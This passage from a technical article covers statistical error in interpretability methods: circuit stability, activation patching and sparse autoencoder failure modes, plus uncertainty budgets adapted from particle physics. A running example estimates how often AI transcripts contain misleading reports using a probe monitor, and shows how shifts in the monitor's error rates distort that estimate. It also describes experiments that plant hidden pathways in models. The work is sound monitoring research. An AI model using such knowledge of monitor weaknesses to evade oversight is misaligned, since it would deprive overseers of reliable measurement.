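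Dividing every score by 3.05 would have passed the two-sided check but left individual scores wrong, because the normalization rescales each block by a different amount. Including the normalization brought the ratio to 0.9999 and raised the MLP blocks' share of the total from 23% to 38%. Since individual scores can be wrong even when their total is correct, a few real interventions on single heads are a useful additional check.

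### How far the scores and circuits vary

An average can be well calibrated even when scores differ greatly between prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026; first released October 2025) measured this variation and traced its effect on circuits. They used three tasks (identifying indirect objects, subject–verb agreement, and choosing a later year than the one in the prompt) and three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B).

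Edges are connections between a model's components. In GPT-2 small, an edge's exactly measured effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. When the effect was estimated with attribution patching, the variation was often larger than the average.

The average score can be precise even when scores vary widely between prompts. With 100 independent prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 5% of the mean, and a standard deviation equal to the mean gives 10%. Some of the variation is also real rather than measurement error. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* that circuits for identifying indirect objects fall into distinct clusters depending on how the prompt is written.

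Selecting a circuit magnifies the remaining uncertainty in the edge scores. If the cutoff for including an edge is 0.100, an edge whose average score falls from 0.101 to 0.099 drops out of the circuit. Méloux and colleagues measured this effect with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

| What changed | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|
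| Prompts resampled from the same dataset, 100 times | 0.561 |
| A new dataset of the same type | 0.790 |
| Prompts reworded | 0.799 |

An index of 0.561 means two circuits with 20 edges each would share about 14 of them. The rows aren't fully comparable, because the rewording test left out subject–verb agreement. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is at least 0.8 over 100 or more resamplings, a standard the average circuit in the top row does not meet.

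The choice of settings mattered more. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, seven combinations of scoring method, averaging method and replacement value each produced a circuit for each task. The lowest overlap with the most typical of the seven circuits was 0.086 on the year task and 0.071 on indirect objects. Given the circuits' sizes, that means three shared edges on the year task and one on indirect objects.

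The circuits for indirect objects were also poor explanations, since they gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Disagreement between them is therefore weak evidence about whether a good circuit would be stable. The year-task result is more troubling, because the two circuits shared only three edges but disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts. This may be another case of the non-identifiability described earlier.

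In another test, the researchers made the contrasting input by adding random noise to the representation of the prompt's words. They varied the noise level from 0.01 to 5, and the overlap between circuits in GPT-2 small was most erratic around 0.2. A stronger disturbance can involve different components, so a circuit found at one noise level may not describe the model's response at another.

### The intervention is itself a choice

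In the earlier example, where component A or component B alone can produce the output, A's measured effect also depends on which run the researcher patches. Replacing A's activation in the original run doesn't change the output, because B still produces it. Putting A's original activation into the contrasting run, where both components are off, fully restores the output.

Researchers call the replacement in the original run noising and the one in the contrasting run denoising. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) shows that the two results differ by an interaction effect, which measures how much a component's influence depends on the rest of the model. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the two prompts differ by a single word, noising and denoising ranked the attention heads almost identically (correlation 0.996). For indirect objects in GPT-2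 medium, where the prompts are less similar, the correlation was only 0.15.

Neither noising nor denoising is always the better reference. Noising gives the backup heads low scores because the primary heads compensate for their loss. Denoising gives almost no score to heads that detect a repeated name, because they affect the output only when other heads are active too. A correction fitted to noising results will reproduce them, including the low scores for backup heads. Choosing prompts that differ as little as possible usually reduces the disagreement between the two methods, though it also narrows what the score describes.

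An effect measured with the rest of the model in one state may not hold in another. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show that patching heads one at a time generally can't reveal whether it does, and they propose a direct test. The researcher changes an earlier head, then measures the output twice, once with a later head's output replaced and once with it held at its original value. The difference is the later head's effect under the new conditions. For one pair of heads in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. This suggests that some effects hold under new conditions even in a circuit where whole groups of heads interact strongly, but Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory, partly because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

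An intervention can also put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds this across a wide range of methods and cites experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15. Such a state may activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, so that the expected answer appears for the wrong reason.

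Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models to test whether researchers could detect when an intervention succeeds by activating one. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so Liu and Chen knew exactly which interventions had succeeded this way. The obvious check, measuring the distance from the altered activation to the nearest normal ones, failed to identify these cases. On a task about gendered pronouns, its AUC was between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than chance, because the altered activations that used a hidden pathway tended to be closer to normal ones than those that didn't.

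A better check holds each neuron in the later layers within the range it has in normal runs that end in the same answer, and measures how much of the effect disappears. Its AUC was 0.82 or higher when a hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

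In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. But the figure was about 30% in one experiment on unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, where Liu and Chen kept Distributed Alignment Search from using the directions that normally carry the information. The method selects directions by whether they change the answer, so it can find pathways the model doesn't ordinarily use. Researchers should check whether the model ordinarily uses a direction found this way before using its effect as the reference value for an attribution score.

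## What can and cannot be corrected in sparse autoencoder readouts

Attribution methods score components that already exist in the network, but training a sparse autoencoder produces the list of features as well as their values. A response correction can repair some errors in the values but not errors in the list.

An SAE's encoder converts an activation vector x into a long list z of nonnegative feature activations. The decoder multiplies each feature activation by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction x̂. The decoder's directions make up the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective as the average of

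‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The two terms are the reconstruction error and the penalty introduced earlier, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature activations and λ sets the penalty's strength. Neither term compares z with the model's true features. Training recovers those features only if using them to reconstruct the activations minimizes the sum of the two terms.

### Shrinkage

Take one feature with a true value of a and no overlap with any other feature. If the SAE reads it as f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, with f at least zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives

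f = max(0, a − λ/2)

With λ = 0.5, true values of 4, 1 and 0.2 give readings of 3.75, 0.75 and 0. Adding 0.25 to every positive reading restores the 4 and the 1. No correction can restore the 0.2, because any true value up to 0.25 also gives a reading of 0. In the response matrix, all true values below 0.25 have the same column.

The offset changes when features overlap. Suppose two features are active together and their directions have cosine similarity ρ. Minimizing the loss then lowers each reading by (λ/2)/(1 + ρ). With λ = 0.5, the offset is 0.25 for perpendicular features (ρ = 0), 0.17 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.5 for ρ = −0.5. A single offset per feature is only approximate, because the right offset depends on which other features are active.

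Researchers have the original activation for every case, so they can correct the readout more directly than with a response matrix, by keeping the SAE's choice of active features and refitting only the magnitudes to the activation. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests this on a toy network that represents 32 features in 8 dimensions. For an SAE with the standard penalty, refitting closed 91% of the reconstruction gap and raised the magnitudes by an average of 22.5%. A TopK SAE has no penalty and instead keeps the k strongest activations for each input. Refitting reduced its error by 65% but changed its average magnitude by only −0.05%, so it had no systematic shrinkage to correct.

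The test measured how well the SAE reconstructed the activations, not how close the refitted magnitudes were to the true ones. If the SAE selected the wrong features, refitting only finds the best magnitudes for those wrong features.

Changing how the autoencoder is trained can also reduce shrinkage. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) lower the penalty on features that are regularly active and raise it on the others. This should nearly remove shrinkage for common features, at some risk to rare ones.

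Overlap between features can shrink a reading even without a sparsity penalty. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two features point in opposite directions and have true values of 1.0 and 0.8. They mostly cancel in the activation, and the SAE outputs 0.2 and 0. True values of 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation, so neither refitting nor using a different SAE would show which values are the true ones. Cui and colleagues prove that SAEs can fully recover the true features when these are so sparse that two are almost never active at once.

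### Missed features

Dividing the count by the efficiency corrects for missed cases only if the efficiency is above zero. At zero efficiency, the count is zero however common the feature is, so rescaling cannot recover the true count.

Many features in an SAE's training data can have an efficiency of zero. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The rarest features appeared in about 3 of every million inputs and the most common in 6 of every 100. They trained four SAE designs, each with the correct dictionary size and number of active features. All four explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%.

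The recovered features were almost all common ones, so the loss is smaller when measured by how often features occur. In this setup, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of occurrences, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. An SAE that recovered exactly those features could still help describe typical text, but it would be useless for finding a behaviour that appears once in 100,000 inputs.

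Explained variance would not have revealed the problem. When Korznikov and colleagues made all the features equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which limits the total number of active features per batch rather than per input, recovered 3 of the 3,200 and still had an explained variance of about 0.67.

An SAE direction can match a true feature and still never activate for it. In Bal's toy network, a well-trained TopK SAE had a close match for all 22 of the features that the network represented well. Two of the matches had cosine similarities above 0.999 but didn't activate on any of 500 inputs containing the feature. Each of these two features pointed opposite to another feature, and the SAE had learned one direction for the pair. Since feature activations can't be negative, the SAE registered only one feature of each pair. Steering in the reverse of the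 shared direction still produced the missing feature's effect on the output, even though the SAE never detected that feature.

Bal also compared a published GPT-2 SAE with 83 hand-written concepts. Only seven concepts had a matching feature, by a looser standard, and one of those features never activated on its concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate a failure rate, but this case shows that the failure also occurs outside toy networks.

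### Random baselines on real models

Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested these scores by training SAEs with parts fixed at or near random values. The table shows their results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best SAE feature for a concept. The editing score measures whether changing SAE features can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

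| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also had a language model describe each feature and tested whether the description predicted when the feature would activate. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the best baseline 0.87.

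The baselines do not match fully trained SAEs as closely as Korznikov and colleagues conclude. The best baseline differs by score, and none does well on all three scores in the table. In the paper's tests across two models, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

The strongest baseline is also only partly random, because its directions could change as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Under this rule, a direction that starts out perpendicular to a true feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this baseline could have learned a great deal. With completely random decoder directions, the editing score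 falls to 0.55.

The probing result is more worrying because random directions scored 0.69 and learned ones 0.72. The scores are probably this close because a dictionary of 73,728 features will contain some that correlate with almost any concept. Finding one SAE feature that predicts a concept fairly well is therefore weak evidence that the SAE learned that concept.

### Absorption

The penalty that shrinks readings can also merge features. In the earlier "short" example, the word has two properties, starting with S and being the word "short". Suppose their directions are perpendicular and each has a value of 1. An SAE with a separate feature for each property needs two activations of 1, giving a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing along the sum of the two directions gives the same reconstruction with one activation of √2, and the penalty is only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "short"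 feature that includes "starts with S", while the main "starts with S" feature stays at zero for this word.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect and reproduced it with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the more general feature into the more specific one. They then found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested on real language models.

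In one Gemma-2-2B SAE, the "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction of a probe for words starting with S. But it activated about five times as strongly as the main "starts with S" feature usually does, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Removing it affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than removing any other SAE feature did.

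A researcher who knows which feature absorbed the property can add its contribution back, but finding all such features is difficult. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, describes a "starts with S" feature that might activate on 95% of S-words and fail on an arbitrary 5%. Checking first letters easily reveals the missed words, but there is no similar way to list every case where a feature for deception should have activated.

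### The wrong sparsity level

An SAE's sparsity level is the average number of its features that are active at once. Researchers usually choose it freely, trading simpler descriptions against better reconstructions. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that setting the level below the true one makes training favor incorrect features.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have lower reconstruction error with the wrong feature directions than with the correct ones. Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions and a value of 1 whenever they occur. In 100 inputs, both occur in 10, only one occurs in another 10, and neither occurs in the remaining 80. The SAE has two latents but can activate only one per input. If the latents have the directions of A and B, the SAE reconstructs the single-feature inputs perfectly but misses one feature in each joint input, for a total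 squared error of 10. If their directions are instead 0.8A + 0.6B and 0.6A + 0.8B, the squared error is 0.36 on each single-feature input and 0.04 on each joint input, for a total of 4.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same reversal with 50 artificial features, of which 11 were active on average. When they allowed the SAE only five active features, the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88, while the trained one had an error of 2.73. They also proved that training moves the SAE away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. Allowing too many active features also mixes features together, but in their tests many features stayed intact.

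A researcher who knew the proportions of the mixture could undo it by inverting the mixing matrix. In the example, this matrix has rows (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and inverting it recovers the directions of A and B. In a language model, the proportions are unknown because finding them requires the true directions.

Researchers can look for signs of mixing and train a better SAE. Features that contain parts of the same true features tend to point in similar directions, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure the average similarity between pairs of decoder directions. In the artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the true sparsity level. In layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below about 200 active features, which was also roughly where probing worked best. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active features. The curve for Gemma was nearly flat over a wide range, so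 the measure is better for ruling out sparsity levels that are far too low than for finding the right one.

### Different dictionaries, equally good reconstructions

Some activations have no unique decomposition for an SAE to recover. In many language models, a few extremely large values, called massive activations, put most of the variance along a single direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) proves that infinitely many TopK SAEs can reconstruct a signal along one direction with no error.

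Their construction uses pairs of features whose unwanted parts cancel. Let the signal be 10v, and let u be any direction perpendicular to v. One pair of features is

0.5v + 0.87u and 0.5v − 0.87u

Activating both features at 10 gives 10v, because the u parts cancel. Any other direction perpendicular to v could replace u. A dictionary built from u and one built from a direction u′ perpendicular to both u and v reconstruct the signal perfectly, yet no feature in one has a cosine similarity above 0.25 with a feature in the other. This is an example of the non-identifiability described earlier.

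Such pairs also distort rankings of feature importance. Removing one feature leaves the other's u part uncancelled, which adds a large error to the activation and makes both features look important. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's SAE features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

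The dominant direction also inflates explained variance. One set of SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Both figures hold because only about 0.11% of the total variance lies outside it.

A penalty on the size of the activations discourages the pairs. In the example, a single feature along v needs an activation of 10, while the pair needs 20 in total. Adding such a penalty to GPT-2's TopK SAEs raised the recurring share of the top 50 features from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction. The penalty that causes shrinkage can thus make the dictionary more reproducible. But most of the top 50 were still only partly aligned with the dominant direction, so the SAEs may have converged on the same decomposition without recovering the true one.

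Delisle and Tan also removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred. Across whole dictionaries, the share that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain only part of the disagreement between SAEs.

### The missing list of true features

A response matrix for an SAE needs a column for each true feature, and the full set of true features is known only in synthetic data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built *SynthSAEBench*, a test with 16,384 known features, including some that tend to occur together and some that occur only when a more general feature does. They match each SAE feature to the closest true feature and record how often the SAE feature activates when the true one is present and when it is absent. A researcher could use these records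 to measure the response of each SAE feature. No SAE design they tested recovered the true features perfectly.

These responses can't be transferred to a language model. The benchmark's true features are linear directions by design, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present it as a minimum test that an SAE should pass before anyone expects it to work on real activations. Even on this benchmark, the results depend on the setup. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs, which contain smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one, matched the true features best. With different training settings and a different measure of recovery, Korznikov and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs came last of four designs.

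Known features are also useful for testing the indirect scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) builds a perfect SAE from the true features and compares it with SAEs whose weights are random or shuffled. A score that can't clearly separate the perfect SAE from the others doesn't measure feature recovery. Delisle and Tan cite the study for the finding that several benchmark scores don't track feature recovery.

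### Using an SAE feature as a yes-or-no detector

One reply is that researchers don't need a complete list of true features. They can pick a concept that people can label, such as "mentions a legal dispute", and treat the SAE feature that seems to match it as a detector. They can then measure the detector's sensitivity and false positive rate on labelled texts, and use the Rogan-Gladen estimator to correct the count of texts it flags.

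This reply is sound within limits. The quantity being measured is now the number of texts that contain the labelled concept, which has a true value whichever dictionary the SAE learned. Shrinkage matters only for activations near the threshold, and mixing with other features appears as false positives. But the correction still requires the detector to respond to new texts as it did to the calibration texts, and absorption makes that unlikely when the mix of cases changes.

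Suppose a "starts with S" feature activates on every S-word except "short" and never on other words. In the calibration text, "short" makes up 5% of S-words, so the measured sensitivity is 95%. In news about short selling, "short" might make up 30% of S-words. A text with 1,000 S-words would produce 700 activations, and dividing by 0.95 gives a corrected count of 737. Measuring sensitivity separately for common words would fix the count in this example, but only because it is easy to see which word the feature misses.

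Calibration texts should come from people who label the concept without seeing the feature's activations. Researchers usually interpret an SAE feature by reading texts that activate it, and sensitivity on those texts is 100% by definition. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had language models write new texts similar to the ones that activated a feature. Many features that seemed easy to interpret often failed to activate on the new texts, even though human reviewers confirmed that the new texts resembled the originals. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew in all seven types of SAE they studied.

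The error rates also apply only to the SAE they were measured on. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter features in SAEs with few active features were usually right when they activated but missed many words. In SAEs with more active features, first-letter features detected more words but produced more false alarms. Bal advises revalidating features after every retraining, just as probes need recalibrating after a model update.

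Once researchers have labels, they can also train an ordinary probe. None of the public Gemma SAEs that Chanin and colleagues tested matched a linear probe at identifying first letters. An SAE feature is most useful as a detector when it reveals a concept that nobody had thought to look for. Researchers can then label a sample of texts to measure the feature's error rates and check whether a probe would do better.

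## Building the uncertainty budget

Most of the error bars so far have covered only random sampling. An uncertainty budget lists every known source of error in a corrected number, gives how much each could change the result, and combines these effects into a total. Physicists routinely publish one alongside a measurement.

### What goes on the list

Kuusela lists seven sources of uncertainty in unfolding. Two are statistical: random variation in the data, and random variation in the simulated events that physicists use to estimate the response matrix. The other five are systematic. Each of the seven has a counterpart for a probe.

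| Source in physics | Counterpart for a probe | How to estimate its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation in the recorded counts | The particular cases the probe read | Binomial formula, or resample whole tasks |
| Limited number of simulated events | Limited calibration set | Binomial formula for each column of K, or resample cases within each true level |
| Regularization bias | The penalty, the early stop or the dropped pattern | Simulate readouts from several plausible true distributions, unfold them and average the errors |
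| Wide-bin bias | Broad labels, such as "misleading", that cover both obvious and subtle cases | Recalculate K with a different mix of cases inside each level |
| Missing confounding variables | Text length, format or topic | Measure K separately for each group, then weight the groups as in the population |
| Uncertain constants in the response function, such as an energy scale | A uniform shift in the probe's scores, for example after a model update | Shift the calibration scores by a plausible amount and recalculate K |
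| A simulator that differs from the real detector | Calibration cases unlike the real ones, such as invented transcripts | Build K from a second kind of calibration case and compare the results |

An uncertainty budget for interpretability often needs two more lines. The first covers disagreement between annotators. A simulation records the true value of every event, but transcripts have to be labeled by people, who may disagree, so the researcher should repeat the correction with each annotator's labels. The second covers variation between training runs, and it applies when the claim is about a type of model rather than one particular model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) compared nine training runs of each of four small language models, with only the random seed differing between runs. Attention heads that attend to the previous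 token emerged at about the same point in every run, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training, but their position in the network varied more. A claim about where these heads are located therefore needs a larger allowance for the seed than a claim about when they form.

One entry often dominates a physics uncertainty budget. Bossi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis note*, unfolded archived collision data from ALEPH, a detector that operated at CERN in the 1990s. They assigned 0.5% to the selection of particle tracks, 1% to the matching of simulated particles with recorded ones, less than 5% to the number of unfolding iterations and up to about 11% to the starting guess. Added in quadrature, the four errors would total only about 12%, even if they all peaked in the same place.

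Bossi and colleagues had only one simulation that included the detector, so they couldn't estimate the last of these errors by switching to another simulator. Instead they reweighted the simulated events to look more like the data, unfolded again and used the difference between the two results as the estimate. A researcher with a single calibration set can do the same by reweighting its cases by length or topic.

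### A budget for the 10,000 transcripts

The company's probe flagged 8% of its transcripts, which gave a corrected prevalence of 4%. The first three lines of the budget come from the earlier calculation. The fourth line allows for a false positive rate on the company's transcripts that is 2 percentage points higher or lower than on the calibration set.

| Source | Uncertainty in the input (points) | Effect on the prevalence (points) |
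|---|---|---|
| Flagged share, from 10,000 transcripts | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| False positive rate, from 400 honest transcripts | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Sensitivity, from 200 misleading transcripts | 2.8 | 0.15 |
| Shift in the false positive rate between the two sets | 2 | 2.6 |
| Total | | 2.9 |

Repeating the correction with a false positive rate of 7% gives a prevalence of 1.4%, and repeating it with 3% gives 6.5%, so the shift moves the estimate by about 2.6 points on average. The total uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared effects. Including it widens the 95% interval from 1.2% to 6.8%, which reflected sampling error alone, to −1.8% to 9.8%, so the company can no longer rule out that none of the reports are misleading.

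Collecting more of the same data would barely help. Calibrating on 1,600 honest transcripts instead of 400 would halve the second entry but reduce the total only to 2.7 points. Labeling honest transcripts from the company's own 10,000 would be more useful, because the false positive rate measured on them would need no allowance for a shift.

The fourth entry also depends on what "2 points" means. The table treats it as a standard error, so larger shifts are possible. If the company considers every shift up to 2 points equally likely and larger ones impossible, the standard error is 2/√3, or 1.2 points. The total then falls to 2.1 points and the interval just reaches zero. The conclusion barely changes, so this choice matters less here than including the entry at all. Some of the shifts measured on real monitors and judges were far larger than 2 points.

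The budget may need other entries. For example, the probe may detect some kinds of misleading report better than others. If the company's transcripts contain more of the subtle kinds and the sensitivity is really 60%, the prevalence is 5.5%, not 4%. Including 1.5 points for this raises the total uncertainty to 3.3 points.

### Why a difference can be firmer than a level

Suppose the company runs the probe on a second set of 10,000 transcripts from the same model and it flags 11%. If t and f are the same as for the first set, the corrected prevalence is 8%. The false positive rate drops out of the numerator when we subtract one estimate from the other:

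θ₂ − θ₁ = (p₂ − p₁) / (t − f) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4.0 points

Sampling contributes 0.55 points to the error and the calibration set only 0.16, which combine to about 0.6. A shift in the false positive rate f that affects both sets equally barely changes the difference, which is 4.1 points if f is 7% and 3.9 if f is 3%. The company therefore has good evidence that misleading reports have become more common, but it doesn't know how common they were to begin with.

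The evidence that the prevalence has doubled is much weaker. The ratio of the two prevalences is (p₂ − f)/(p₁ − f), where p₁ and p₂ are the measured rates and f is the false positive rate. The sensitivity cancels in this ratio, but the false positive rate does not. The ratio is 2.0 if f is 5%, 1.6 if f is 3% and 4.0 if f is 7%.

Physicists use ratios to cancel differences in efficiency. One well-known measurement tests whether a B meson, a short-lived particle, decays to a kaon and two muons as often as to a kaon and two electrons. Standard theory predicts that the ratio of the two rates, called R_K, is very close to 1. Since the detector misses different shares of muons and electrons, physicists divide the measured ratio by the same ratio for decays through the J/ψ, a particle known to decay to muons and electrons equally often. In *Test of lepton universality in beauty-quark decays* (2021),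 efficiency corrections changed the J/ψ ratio by 20% but R_K by only 3%. The result differed from theory by 3.1 standard errors, which physicists regard as evidence of a new effect.

The effect disappeared when the LHCb collaboration reanalysed the same data in *Measurement of lepton universality parameters in B⁺→K⁺ℓ⁺ℓ⁻ and B⁰→K*⁰ℓ⁺ℓ⁻ decays* (2022). The electron sample had included other particles misidentified as electrons, and dividing by the J/ψ ratio could not correct for them. Stricter identification shifted R_K by 0.064, and modelling the remaining contamination shifted it by another 0.038. Together, these shifts were more than twice the total uncertainty of the earlier result. The new value, 0.949, agrees with theory.

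The contamination is now the largest entry in the budget. In the 2022 analysis, it contributed 2.2% to a total systematic uncertainty of 2.3% on R_K. It was also the largest entry, at 5.2%, in *Test of lepton flavour universality with B⁰→K*⁰ℓ⁺ℓ⁻ decays* (2026). The 2021 budget failed because it didn't adequately account for one source, and precise estimates of the others couldn't make up for that.

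### When the two sets don't share a response

The 4-point difference depends on the probe having the same error rates on both sets. Fiedler derives the bias that results when they differ. If a researcher corrects set A with rates measured on set B, the estimate for A is too high by

[θ_A (t_A − t_B) + (1 − θ_A)(f_A − f_B)] / (t_B − f_B)

At a prevalence of 4%, a difference in the false positive rate changes the flag rate 24 times as much as an equal difference in sensitivity. A false positive rate of 8.1% on the second set would explain the whole rise in flags even if prevalence had not changed.

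The balance is different for a common property. In Fiedler's mathematics comparison, shared calibration wrongly ranked Gemma 3 behind Qwen 2.5. Gemma's true accuracy was 74%. One judge's sensitivity was 6 points lower on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's, and its false positive rate was 6 points higher. The formula gives a bias of −5.4 points, which accounts for most of the correction's 7.3-point underestimate of Gemma's accuracy.

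Fiedler also simulated comparisons between two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points. When t − f differed by 0.05 between the models, the shared-calibration intervals contained the true difference less than 95% of the time even for moderately good judges, and coverage fell further with worse judges. In a second simulation, t − f was 0.3 for one model and up to 0.6 for the other. At the largest gap, the corrected comparison had more bias and lower coverage than the raw scores. PPI++, which used separate labels for each model, kept coverage near 95% throughout the first simulation and remained fairly stable in the second.

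Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in t − f with an interval. For a rare property, this check can miss the most important error, a change in the false positive rate. Suppose the second set has a sensitivity of 83%, a false positive rate of 8% and an unchanged prevalence of 4%. The probe flags 11% of the set and t − f is still 0.75, but the shared correction gives a prevalence of 8%, twice the true value. A small upward shift in all the scores could produce this pattern, so researchers should compare the false positive rates directly. That takes many labels, because with 400 honest transcripts from each set, a rise from 5% to 8% is only 1.7 standard errors.

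Measuring both rates separately for each set removes the assumption, but the errors then no longer cancel in the difference. With 600 labels per set, the error on the 4-point difference would rise from 0.6 to about 2.0 points. Unrelated errors in the two sets can even add up. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* tested three differences between experimental conditions (+2.3, +7.0 and −16.7 percentage points) by allowing the rate in each condition to be wrong by up to 5 points. Each difference could then be wrong by up to 10 points, so only the −16.7-point difference was certain to keep its sign.

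### Intervals around a biased estimate

The budget for the transcripts has no line for regularization because a yes-or-no correction doesn't use any. A graded probe usually needs it, and the resulting bias makes ordinary intervals too optimistic. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which allows for random scatter but not for bias. Kuusela gives the probability that such an interval contains the true value:

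coverage = Φ(b + 1.96) − Φ(b − 1.96)

Here b is the bias divided by the standard error, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With no bias, coverage is 95%. A bias of half a standard error reduces it to 92%, a bias of one standard error to 83%, and a bias of two to 48%. More data can lower coverage further, because four times as many cases halve the standard error, which doubles b if the bias stays the same.

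The table applies the formula to the number of weak cases in the three-level probe example, using the two populations and penalty strengths from the section on regularized inversion.

| Penalty strength δ | Width of the interval | Coverage, truth (600, 300, 100) | Coverage, truth (200, 600, 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±291 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.001 | ±182 | 95% | 82% |
| 0.01 | ±42 | 73% | 0% |

The strongest penalty gives the narrowest interval, but the interval's coverage is too low even for the first population, where the penalty improved the estimate.

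Analysts often estimate regularization bias by slightly changing the regularization strength and seeing how far the result moves. Bossi and colleagues, for example, compared four iterations with three. The shift measures the result's sensitivity to that choice, but it can be much smaller than the bias when the iteration converges slowly, as in the earlier D'Agostini example. Unfolding data simulated from several plausible populations gives a better indication of the bias, provided that one of those populations resembles the true one.

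### Three ways to restore coverage

The simplest remedy is to regularize less than would be best for the histogram itself. In Kuusela's simulations, the strength that minimized the average squared error left a sizeable bias, and coverage fell well below the target. A weaker setting makes the estimate noisier but brings coverage closer to 95%, as in the middle row of the table.

Another remedy is to estimate the bias and subtract it. Kuusela and Panaretos (2015), in *Statistical Unfolding of Elementary Particle Spectra*, estimate the bias by simulation. They treat the current estimate as the truth, simulate data from it, unfold the simulated data and measure how far the average result falls from that estimate. They subtract this bias to get a better estimate, then repeat the process. In their tests, coverage came close to the target and the intervals became only modestly longer.

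Bias correction widens the interval more when the readouts contain little information about the missing pattern. In the population with 600 weak cases, the estimate with δ = 0.01 averages 371. One round of correction raises it to 404, and ten rounds to 551. Coverage is then about 93%, but the interval has grown from ±42 to about ±240. With enough rounds, the procedure would undo the penalty and return the direct inversion.

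The remaining remedy, for wide-bin bias, is to unfold into narrow bins and then combine them. Stanley and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets from a spectrum with peaks at −2 and 2, but built the response matrix from a slightly different one, with peaks at −1.8 and 1.8. When they unfolded directly into ten wide bins, the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time in seven of them. When they unfolded into 40 narrow bins and combined these into the same ten, coverage was correct in every bin. The intervals were wider, but requiring nonnegative counts made them much narrower.

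Narrow bins do not protect against every wrong assumption. When Stanley and colleagues built a response matrix from a spectrum that fitted the data well but oscillated strongly, some intervals failed even with 40 bins. For a probe, narrow bins also require finer labels, which people may be unable to assign reliably.

### Combining the entries

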